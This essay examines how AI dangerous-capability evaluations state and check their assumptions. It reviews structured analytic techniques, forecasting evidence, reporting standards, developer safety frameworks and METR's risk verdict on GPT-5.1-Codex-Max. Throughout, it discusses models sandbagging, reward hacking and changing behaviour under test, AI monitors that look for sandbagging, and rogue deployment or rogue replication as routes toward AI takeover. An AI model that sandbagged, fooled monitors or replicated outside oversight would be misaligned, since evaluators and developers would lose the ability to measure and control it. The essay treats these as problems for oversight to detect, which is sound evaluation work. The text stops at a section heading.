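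The reply is partly persuasive for AI evaluations, because their readers mostly can't repeat the tests and need to see the reasoning. But using a technique doesn't guarantee transparency. Artner and colleagues found that some intelligence products that used one still left their key assumptions, or the logic behind the technique, unclear. A clear record of bad reasoning is also useful only if somebody checks it. Otherwise, the technique has taken time and may have made the answer slightly worse.

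### Premortems and devil's advocates

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein, who developed the technique, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The claim comes from experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who studied the explanations people produced for an event but did not check whether they were correct. They also found that telling people the event was certain changed their explanations, while placing it in the past made little difference by itself.

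Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem directly by having 178 people evaluate a plan for responding to a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method such as listing the plan's weaknesses. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. That is an improvement if they had been overconfident, but the experiment could not establish how much confidence the plan deserved, so the objection about opposite biases applies in full. A developer could reasonably use a premortem to collect ways a verdict might be wrong, since more ideas are useful even if some are bad. Any change in the staff's confidence afterward is much weaker evidence about the verdict.

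Devil's advocacy has a longer experimental record, mostly from business decisions. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions when an advocate criticized an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups came up with more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. That fits the suspicion that people discount an argument when they know the speaker has been told to make it.

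### No test of the assumptions check

No controlled experiment seems to have tested the key assumptions check, the technique closest to an assumption audit. Artner and colleagues called for controlled experiments on structured techniques in general, but the experiments since then have mostly tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

The results for ACH are only a rough guide to how well the assumptions check would work, because ACH's worst fault is the way it combines evidence, and an assumptions check does not combine evidence. The check could still be noisy, since two teams might produce very different lists and disagree about which items matter. It could also introduce bias, because listing the ways a verdict might fail will probably lower confidence in the verdict whether or not it is sound.

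Researchers could test the check by giving two groups of auditors the same evaluation report and having only one group use the check, a design suggested for assumption-based planning.

### Adjusting and averaging the answers

Some statistical methods have a better record than the techniques. They work on judgments people have already made, so nobody needs training.

One method adjusts a person's probabilities so that they obey the rules of probability. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model failed for exactly one of four reasons, and gives inability a probability of 60%, weak elicitation 40%, sandbagging 20% and a broken task 20%. These add up to 140%. The smallest change that brings the total to 100% is to subtract 10 points from each, which gives 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. Dividing each number by the total instead gives about 43%, 29%, 14% and 14%. When Mandel and colleagues applied the subtraction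 method to their 50 analysts' estimates, the average error fell from 23 points to 15, and the gap between the ACH group and the others almost disappeared. Division did slightly better, with an error of 13 points.

Another method is to average several people's answers. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted probabilities brought the error down to 9 points, 61% below where it started. Most of the benefit came from the first three analysts.

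The 61% figure overstates the benefit of averaging, because averaging pulls every answer toward 25%, which was not far from the truth in this problem. Averages of random numbers improved by a similar amount. The results for ranking the four tribes are harder to dismiss. Averaging steadily improved the analysts' ranking but not the ranking from random numbers, so the analysts must have had some real knowledge that individual error had hidden. Still, this was a single problem, and using the population shares as answers would have been almost as accurate as averaging the answers of 50 professionals.

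Agencies can also pool judgments through a prediction market, in which people trade on the answers to questions. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that a market inside the US intelligence community was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. The reports rarely gave probabilities, so five analysts who had not written them estimated the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalyzed the data and disputed the conclusion. A report might look inaccurate because the analysts misread it.

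Recalibration corrects a consistent error in one direction. If events that a team calls 70% likely happen 85% of the time, a reader can treat the team's next 70% as 85%. Mandel and Barnes found that such a correction removed much of the underconfidence in intelligence forecasts. Recalibration avoids the problem of opposite biases because the team's record shows which way to adjust its estimates. But it requires a long list of past judgments with stated probabilities and known outcomes. An evaluation team could start such a list by recording, with each verdict, the probability that an outsider will get the model past the threshold within six months.

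### Training forecasters

Training can improve the judgments themselves. The Good Judgment Project, led by Mellers and Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organizers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to start from base rates, average different estimates and watch for common biases.

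The tournaments scored forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and what happened. In its simplest form, for a single yes-or-no event:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that trained forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in each of four years. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

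This gain in accuracy is modest, but it was measured on real questions in a randomized comparison that held up four times. No structured technique discussed here has comparable evidence. Unlike ACH, the training asks for base rates and explicit probabilities, and the forecasters later learned how accurate they had been. The training does not guarantee good forecasts about AI, since superforecasters also overestimated how many novices would succeed in Active Site's laboratory trial.

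### Language models as analysts

Developers increasingly use AI models to help run evaluations, so it matters whether the techniques help models too. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the conclusions from 988 documents, including research papers and accident reports, and asked 15 language models to suggest hypotheses worth investigating. Each model worked once without help and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts overall, but much less so in biomedicine.

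The techniques had no consistent effect. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model without them, gained 88 rating points, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost nearly 60, and its share of wins fell from 72% to 57%. Some models used the techniques to produce a rich set of possibilities and then left most of them out of the final answer.

The effect also depended on the subject. Most of Opus 4.6's decline came in the scientific fields, where it had to submit a single hypothesis. In accident investigations, where it could submit several, it lost only 9 points, and GLM-5.1 gained 102. Finding out why a model failed a test is more like investigating an accident, so the techniques may do less harm there than they did overall. But the judge rated how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true. The library includes an assumptions check, but the ratings are for the whole library and don't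 measure the check by itself.

Other researchers are building the techniques into software. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to lay out competing judgments with the evidence and assumptions behind each. In one scenario, an analyst uses it to assess whether the United States can close a gap in its rare-earth magnet supply within five years. The developers evaluated the tool through such scenarios and expert feedback, which can show that a tool is usable but not that its users reach better conclusions.

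### When the analyst can run another test

In all the ACH experiments, the researchers decided what evidence people would see. An intelligence analyst is often in that position, but an AI evaluator can usually run another test. A 1960 experiment by Wason is closer to the evaluator's situation. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and had them look for it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and proposed sets that fitted, such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so the answer was always yes and they learned little. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that their guess was wrong.

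Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play a similar game with up to 45 turns. They tested two instructions developed for people. The first was to take a property of the model's last set and try the opposite. The second was to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. The table shows average results separately for models that reason at length before answering and for those that do not.

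| Models | No special instruction | Try the opposite | Look for two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reason first | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but this matches only the results for models that reason before answering. For the other models, looking for two rules mostly lowered the success rate. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old by now. Even so, the "opposite" instruction is very simple, and it raised or maintained the success rate in every case.

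Evaluators should choose tests that would come out differently if their current belief were wrong. If a tester thinks a model cannot write working exploits and runs ten more tasks with the same scaffold, they are acting like a participant who proposes 8, 10, 12. Changing the scaffold or adding a correct demonstration has a much better chance of exposing an error. Jhaveri and colleagues note that a test expected to confirm a belief can also refute it, if the belief is too broad. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra can break into many hardened systems is a belief of this kind, so testing Astra on more such systems would be a good check, even though OpenAI would expect it to succeed.

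ACH may be more useful in this setting than its record suggests. Its only clear benefit was helping analysts tell which evidence was useful, and evaluators need that skill to decide what to test next. An evaluator could reasonably draw up Heuer's table, use it to find a test whose result would distinguish between the leading explanations, and then estimate probabilities instead of using the column totals. Nobody has tested this combination, and rating evidence supplied by somebody else may be easier than thinking of a new experiment.

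Psychological differences between the two professions are probably a smaller obstacle to transferring the techniques. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter in Whitesmith's book, pooled earlier research and found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or the order of evidence affects intelligence analysis differently from other work.

Running new tests has limits, however. Wason's hidden rule stayed the same however people tested it, but a model that recognizes an evaluation may change its behavior, so a series of well-chosen tests could consistently point to the wrong answer. Some assumptions also can't be tested on a model at all. Evaluators who need to know how many people would attempt an attack, or how skilled they would be, are in much the same position as intelligence analysts. For those questions, collecting separate estimates from at least three people, correcting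 any that are inconsistent and averaging the results has more experimental support than any of the structured techniques, and takes less time.

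## How AI evaluators disclose and check assumptions

Outsiders can question an assumption only if they know evaluators made it. They get much of their information from model reports, also called system cards, in which developers describe the safety tests of a new model. They can also read developers' safety frameworks and the reports of independent evaluators, some of whom see information that the public does not. Readers can often learn from these documents how a test worked, but much less often what result would have changed the conclusion.

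### A checklist for model reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting dangerous capability evaluations after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has six parts, and its first version covers only benchmarks related to chemical and biological misuse.

| Part of the standard | Examples of what a report should contain |
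|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, the results that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, how they were scored, and whether an automated grader was compared with others |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and the elicitation techniques |
| Model performance | The uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions |
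| Baseline performance | Who the human comparison group were and how testers drew out their performance |
| Interpretation | What would have falsified the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results, and any notable disagreements |

The checklist has 28 questions, but no more than 23 normally apply to a single benchmark because some are alternatives. For example, one set is for tests that people grade and another is for tests that a model grades. If a developer considers a detail too dangerous to publish, it can show the detail to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement instead.

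The question about safeguards is included because attackers may get around a model's refusals. Testing only a version with safeguards can therefore make the model look less dangerous than it is.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to rate how well an evaluation is reported, not the evaluation itself, so a developer could get full marks for describing a poor test well. The checklist also leaves out human uplift trials. The baseline it covers is how well people do on the same questions, so a report could satisfy every item without stating the uplift baseline.

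### What three model reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, so the industry was probably doing worse overall. Two analysts scored most of the evaluations separately, all three authors settled the disagreements, and the companies could then object. The authors had helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent test of whether its criteria are the right ones.

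Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. Reporting also varied within the o3 report, which at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a benchmark on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The Claude 4 report's best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. Developers could therefore have improved their reports considerably by adopting one another's practices.

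Nobody met seven of the criteria, so copying would not have helped with those. Three of the seven are especially important for an assumption audit: giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have falsified the conclusion.

Without a full account of elicitation, a reader can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the capability or because the test failed to elicit it. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out details because those details could help attackers or are commercially valuable. They recommend that an independent party check the full details and publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

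Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the missing falsification conditions. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither explained how a different set of results would have changed its verdict. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish, in advance, an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected. This seems a reasonable compromise, because developers could still use their judgment but would have to explain why they had set aside their own warning signs.

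Small details of a test's format can matter a lot. For the o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer from several. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. The easier version may not have been able to detect the improvement.

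OpenAI disclosed the answer format but not how it might affect the result. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the format it used made the test easier, as it did when it changed another benchmark from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher on three tests and about the same on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did, so those scores aren't directly comparable.

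In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without printing an example. Readers therefore can't tell whether a high score shows recall of facts or the ability to plan. Publishing one redacted question would have made this much clearer with little risk of contamination.

Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the exercise on newer models, but nobody seems to have published a later round of scoring against STREAM. The three reports also predate the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time, so developers may have met some of the seven criteria since then.

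### How safety frameworks score

A model report describes tests that a developer has run, while a safety framework describes what the developer intends to do for every model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the frameworks of 12 developers for SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risk management. They used 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In a 2026 revision, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

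Three of the criteria are closely related to auditing assumptions: whether the framework states the assumptions behind the developer's "assurance processes", whether it justifies the claim that testers' elicitation matches what attackers could achieve, and whether outsiders will replicate the evaluations.

| Developer | States assumptions behind assurance | Justifies elicitation | Outside replication |
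|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 10% | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column covers assurance processes, which are ways of showing that a model will not cause harm even though it has dangerous capabilities. The concern here is mainly loss of control. DeepMind's 50% therefore does not measure how well the company states the assumptions behind its capability tests. On Stelling and colleagues' scale, 50% means that important gaps remain.

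OpenAI's 90% for justifying elicitation and the finding that the o3 report did not fully describe it can both be right, because the 90% is for OpenAI's framework, a separate document. OpenAI published the two a day apart. Someone who read both would have known that OpenAI meant to match attackers' efforts, but would not have had enough detail to judge whether it had.

Stelling and colleagues warn that developers may do more or less than they promise in their frameworks. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The ratings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and it has since issued several newer versions.

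The scores also depend on the raters' judgment. Between the first version of the study and the revision, OpenAI's score for having a policy to pause development rose from 25% to 50%, and Meta's fell from 75% to 50%. Differences of that size between two developers are therefore not very informative. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The broad pattern is more reliable, because a score of zero usually means the raters found nothing on the subject.

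### What evaluators are advised to report

In May 2026 OpenAI published recommendations for outside evaluators. The main one is to state what claim a test is meant to support, since the right scaffold and budget depend on the claim. To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest setup a capable user could plausibly build. To compare two models, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget. To test safeguards, they should match the resources of the attacker they have in mind.

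OpenAI also recommends reporting the budget in detail, including tokens, retries, time and money. Where testers can measure success over repeated attempts, they should consider giving the expected cost of one success:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If an attempt costs $10 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. That is little money to an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, even though a score of 5% looks low. Reporting the cost per success makes visible the assumption about the attacker's resources, which a success rate at a fixed budget would hide.

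OpenAI recommends that evaluators call a result a lower bound if scores are still rising at the largest budget. It also asks them to explain how they looked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases changed the score. These are good recommendations, and they cover most of what changed the results in the ablations. But OpenAI does not ask evaluators to state what results would have changed their conclusion, an omission that Reed and colleagues also found in the model reports. OpenAI also allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, but does not propose who should decide whether one is justified.

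Government institutes have given similar advice. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and their reasons for the final choice. A reader who sees only the final setup can't tell how many prompts the testers tried. Evaluators should also record which company ran the model for them, since the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider.

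The Network's guidance is for automated tests with fixed questions. It leaves out agent tasks and uplift trials, which include the most realistic tests of dangerous capabilities. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover how to decide from a score whether a model has a dangerous capability.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain where their results may not apply and disclose their relationship with the developer. It says the public should get enough information to understand the result, while trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material and the developer may need full details of any weakness. It also recommends that evaluators keep a large part of their test questions private to limit contamination.

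ISED also calls for a confidence interval on almost every score. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The interval accounts for chance in which questions the testers chose from a larger set of similar ones, but not for the possibility that the whole set is a poor proxy for an attack. A narrow interval can therefore make a verdict look more certain than it is. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly warns that common ways of analyzing benchmark results may rely on implicit assumptions.

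All this advice is voluntary and recent. In early 2026 the same agency was still asking for comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". None of this guidance includes a penalty for leaving out an assumption, whereas Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions.

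### Asking the developer

Outside testers cannot check some assumptions by running a model, such as those about how the developer trained it or how closely staff monitor it inside the company. When METR reviewed GPT-5 in 2025, it therefore asked OpenAI to confirm the points on an "assurance checklist." It published a similar table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the practice from single models to whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. They also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could reveal.

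METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. This conclusion depends on the companies' internal systems and safeguards, so nobody could have reached it from public models alone.

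METR has to take some answers on trust, which is a weakness of the method. With access to a model, METR can compare what the company says about it with what the model does, but it cannot check answers about training or staff practices this way. Honest answers can also be wrong. OpenAI sincerely underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and would presumably have given an evaluator the same mistaken estimate. An evaluator should therefore ask how the company knows something as well as whether it is true.

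METR also discloses that any company could have left the project without public notice at any point before approving the release of its information. Four companies stayed, but readers would not necessarily have known if a fifth had left. A company with embarrassing answers would have had the most reason to leave, so the published answers could make the industry look better than it is.

Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It states that, apart from the cases noted in the report, nothing important to those conclusions was missing. This statement is useful because METR has seen the redacted material, but readers can't check whether a detail that seemed minor to METR would have mattered to them.

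METR also needs companies to keep working with it, and it acknowledges that this affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Cutting such claims is normal editing, but an evaluator that didn't need future access might choose differently which ones to cut.

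Unverified answers and redactions also limit METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic.

On one point, some companies had done more than they had committed to in writing. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. But in METR's 2026 project, the participating companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

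### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to defend their assumptions. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. To demonstrate it, a developer has to defend at least part of the inference from proxy task to real attack, even if nobody asks for a list of assumptions.

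Signatories also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. An official with technical staff could question its reasoning more closely than most members of the public could. How much this helps to check assumptions will depend on whether the Office questions that reasoning.

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. According to Stelling and colleagues, it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

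Fining developers for breaking their own promises encourages them to keep those promises, but also to make vague ones. A developer that commits to a specific token budget for its hacking tests can be caught using a smaller one, while a developer that promises "appropriate" elicitation is much less likely to be fined. Stelling and colleagues found that several leading companies had already replaced clear commitments with words such as "may" and "as appropriate", though they do not show that legal risk was the cause. A law that required developers to state specific assumptions would avoid part of this problem, because developers could then be punished for leaving an assumption out.

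### Whether disclosure improves verdicts

McCaslin and colleagues argue for disclosure partly by analogy with fields they think have benefited from it, and they expect AI evaluation to benefit too. Medicine has reporting standards for clinical trials, social scientists preregister their analyses, and machine learning researchers use reproducibility checklists. The analogy is reasonable, but researchers in those fields can often repeat one another's experiments. Outsiders frequently can't repeat a dangerous capability evaluation, because the questions, the scaffold or the version of the model is private.

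Reed and colleagues audited what model reports contain, and Stelling and colleagues audited what developers promise. Neither audit tested whether verdicts backed by more disclosure are more accurate.

The virology test is the best evidence that disclosure can let outsiders correct the interpretation of a score. Because OpenAI had disclosed the answer format, Reed and colleagues could compare OpenAI's result with SecureBio's and point out that the apparent lack of progress might come from the format. This does not show that OpenAI's verdict on o3 was wrong or that OpenAI changed it.

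Comparing model reports' STREAM scores with how often outsiders later find serious errors in the evaluations could be misleading. Developers that report more fully may also test more carefully, which would make disclosure look more effective than it is. But errors are also easier to find in a detailed report, so the most open developers might seem to make the most mistakes.

A fairer test would use evaluations whose weaknesses have since come to light. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to read either the full account of an evaluation or a typical model report, then ask them how much higher the model would score with better elicitation. If the reviewers who read the full account gave estimates no closer to the scores outsiders later achieved, fuller reporting would have made the evaluation easier to inspect without improving the reviewers' judgments.

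## One published verdict, audited step by step

In November 2025 METR judged that OpenAI's new coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, posed little risk of two kinds, and that the same would probably be true of OpenAI's models for another six months. This is a good verdict to audit because METR published its reasoning in detail, including what it had to accept without checking, and because the six months are over.

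METR assessed two dangers. The first was that AI would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or set off very rapid progress in some other way. The second was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires, keeps and defends the resources it needs to run independently of people. METR treats both as precursors of an AI takeover and considers a takeover unlikely while neither is possible. It did not assess misuse, such as help with weapons, or whether the model was aligned.

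METR argued in three steps:

1. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's had been 2 hours 17 minutes.
2. If OpenAI's models kept improving at their past rate, the worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Most other ways of making the projection stayed below 20 hours.
3. Even a model with a 20-hour time horizon would be too weak for either danger.

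For the projection, METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave one estimate of the model's current time horizon and one of OpenAI's rate of improvement. METR then assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house 60 days earlier, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results for each future date.

The verdict applies only "if trends hold", and METR said it could not rule out a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. A sudden jump would therefore have made the verdict inapplicable rather than false. Anyone who wanted to know whether OpenAI's next models would be safe also had to estimate for themselves how likely a jump was.

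### Listing the assumptions

Part of the list is easy to compile because METR published five assumptions about OpenAI alongside the company's assurances on each. The auditor added the right-hand column below.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR | If it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not teach the model to mislead testers | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The scores and the written reasoning could both be misleading |
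| The model is not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Its capabilities fit the trend in training compute, and OpenAI saw no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed | A clean monitoring record would be weaker evidence |
| OpenAI's own evidence agrees with METR's | OpenAI knew of nothing that contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | The time horizon could be far too low |
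| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work or evaluations, and gave it no security-critical work without some human oversight | The model could have tampered with the evidence |
| The 20-hour bound is reasonable | Confidential | The forecast could be too low |

METR says it did not verify these statements and assumed they were true. The statements still affected its confidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. All five assurances also come from one company, so if one is wrong, the others could easily be wrong too.

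The rest of the list has to come from METR's method:

- The tasks, scaffold and token budget bring out what the model can do.
- Counting reward hacks as failures does not hide real ability.
- The model is not sandbagging.
- OpenAI's internal models are no more than about two months ahead.
- OpenAI's models keep improving at roughly their past rate.
- Agents do worse in the real world than on benchmarks.
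- Neither danger arises below a time horizon of 20 hours.
- The two dangers cover the main routes to a takeover.

### What METR's checks changed

METR tested several of these assumptions by changing them and recalculating the time horizon.

| Change | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven flawed tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count reward hacks as successes | 3 h 50 min |
| Make both changes | about 5 h 15 min |
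| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold | under 1 h |

METR concluded that none of these results would change its verdict. A simple scaffold with compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's own, though METR could not run either alternative on exactly the same tasks. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used, and the model improved only modestly beyond 5 million. Weak elicitation is therefore unlikely to explain the low score, at least with the methods known at the time.

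The evidence on sandbagging is thinner. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, using an AI monitor for some and people for others. The monitor flagged seven runs, and reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR admitted that its evidence was weak, but also argued that a model of this generation was probably too unreliable to deceive testers without leaving traces. It inferred that unreliability from earlier models, so the measurement, like the forecast, relies on the assumption that progress is steady.

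An auditor should also record how little time METR had. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the model under test, so METR collected the main results after that date. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a full measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks.

A more important limit is that METR applied the checks to the model's current ability and did not publish a new projection for each. Making both changes nearly doubles the time horizon, from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes. If the worst case for April rises in proportion, it goes from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 26 hours, well above the 20 hours that METR judged safe.

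This does not overturn the verdict. Removing the flawed tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same 28% or so, and METR knew from experience that GPT-5 was not dangerous in either way. If a new scoring method gives every model a longer time horizon, the level at which models become dangerous must be higher on that scale too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also supports the verdict. It found that errors in how long the tasks take people could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. METR's verdict can survive large errors that affect all models alike, but it is much less safe against an error that affects only the newest model.

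### Three assumptions that carry more weight

The rate of progress matters a great deal even without a dramatic break from trend. METR's measurement lay between two of its own trends, one in which time horizons double every seven months and a more recent one in which they double every four. The five months to April plus the two-month head start make seven months of growth. If the true time horizon was at the top of the confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, it would grow to 11 hours 40 minutes on the slower trend and almost 20 hours on the faster one. A pessimistic reading of the measurement combined with the faster trend is therefore enough to use up the whole margin.

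The assumption that benchmarks overstate real ability is more important for one danger than for the other. METR had seen agents solve hour-long programming problems and then make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. It treated its projections as upper limits on what agents could do in practice. For AI research, though, METR has a second argument that doesn't need this gap. Suppose people check all the AI's work and redo whatever it gets wrong. Then:

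speed-up = 1 ÷ (checking time + share of work redone)

Both terms are fractions of the time people would need to do everything themselves. METR thought that, at least in some areas, checking code would take more than 10% of the time needed to write it, which rules out a tenfold speed-up there. It also expected agents to keep failing more than 20% of day-long tasks. If people had to redo that 20%, the speed-up could not exceed fivefold even if checking took no time. Automatic retries that use little compute would weaken this argument, but it does not depend on benchmarks overstating what agents can do.

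For rogue replication, METR relied more heavily on the gap, arguing that an agent hiding from police and fraud investigators would need to be far more reliable than current ones. That is plausible for a single agent, but many copies could try, and only some would have to succeed. Poor average performance in the real world is therefore less reassuring for rogue replication than for research.

The assurances are important because METR had no substitute for some of them. If OpenAI had withheld a technique that quadrupled the model's time horizon, that horizon would already have been nearly 11 hours. Some of METR's other evidence, such as benchmark scores, also came from OpenAI. The confidential assurance about the 20-hour bound is the hardest for readers to judge. METR chose the 60-day head start before OpenAI told it anything relevant, and says the later information made it more confident,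 but outsiders can't see why.

The verdict depends largely on these three assumptions, but it also requires METR to be right that a time horizon of 20 hours is too short for either danger. METR never said what time horizon would be enough. It acknowledged that AI systems might contribute to a takeover by sabotaging the companies that use them, but it left this route out because a convincing assessment might require much deeper cooperation from the developer.

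### Signposts for the next six months

An auditor in November 2025 could have set a signpost for each of the three.

| Assumption | Signpost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No break in the trend | An OpenAI model exceeds the projected worst case on comparable tasks, with the same scoring | METR may test the model late or not at all |
| Benchmarks overstate real ability | Agents do as well on ordinary assigned work as on benchmark tasks of the same length | Companies hold most of the data |
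| OpenAI's assurances are true | OpenAI or an outsider reveals a fact that contradicts one of the five | Silence is weak evidence that they are true |

METR's task suite in November 2025 might have been unable to show that a model had reached the trend signpost of 13 hours 25 minutes. To find the longest time horizon its tasks could measure, METR imagined a composite agent that matched the best existing agent on every task. Even this unrealistically lucky agent reached only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the flawed tasks. Anyone relying on the signpost would therefore have needed harder tasks first.

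METR did add harder tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours grew from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR used estimates for the others. The change also raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, and it shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Any comparison between a new measurement and the old projection has to allow for these shifts.

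### OpenAI's models stayed below the projection

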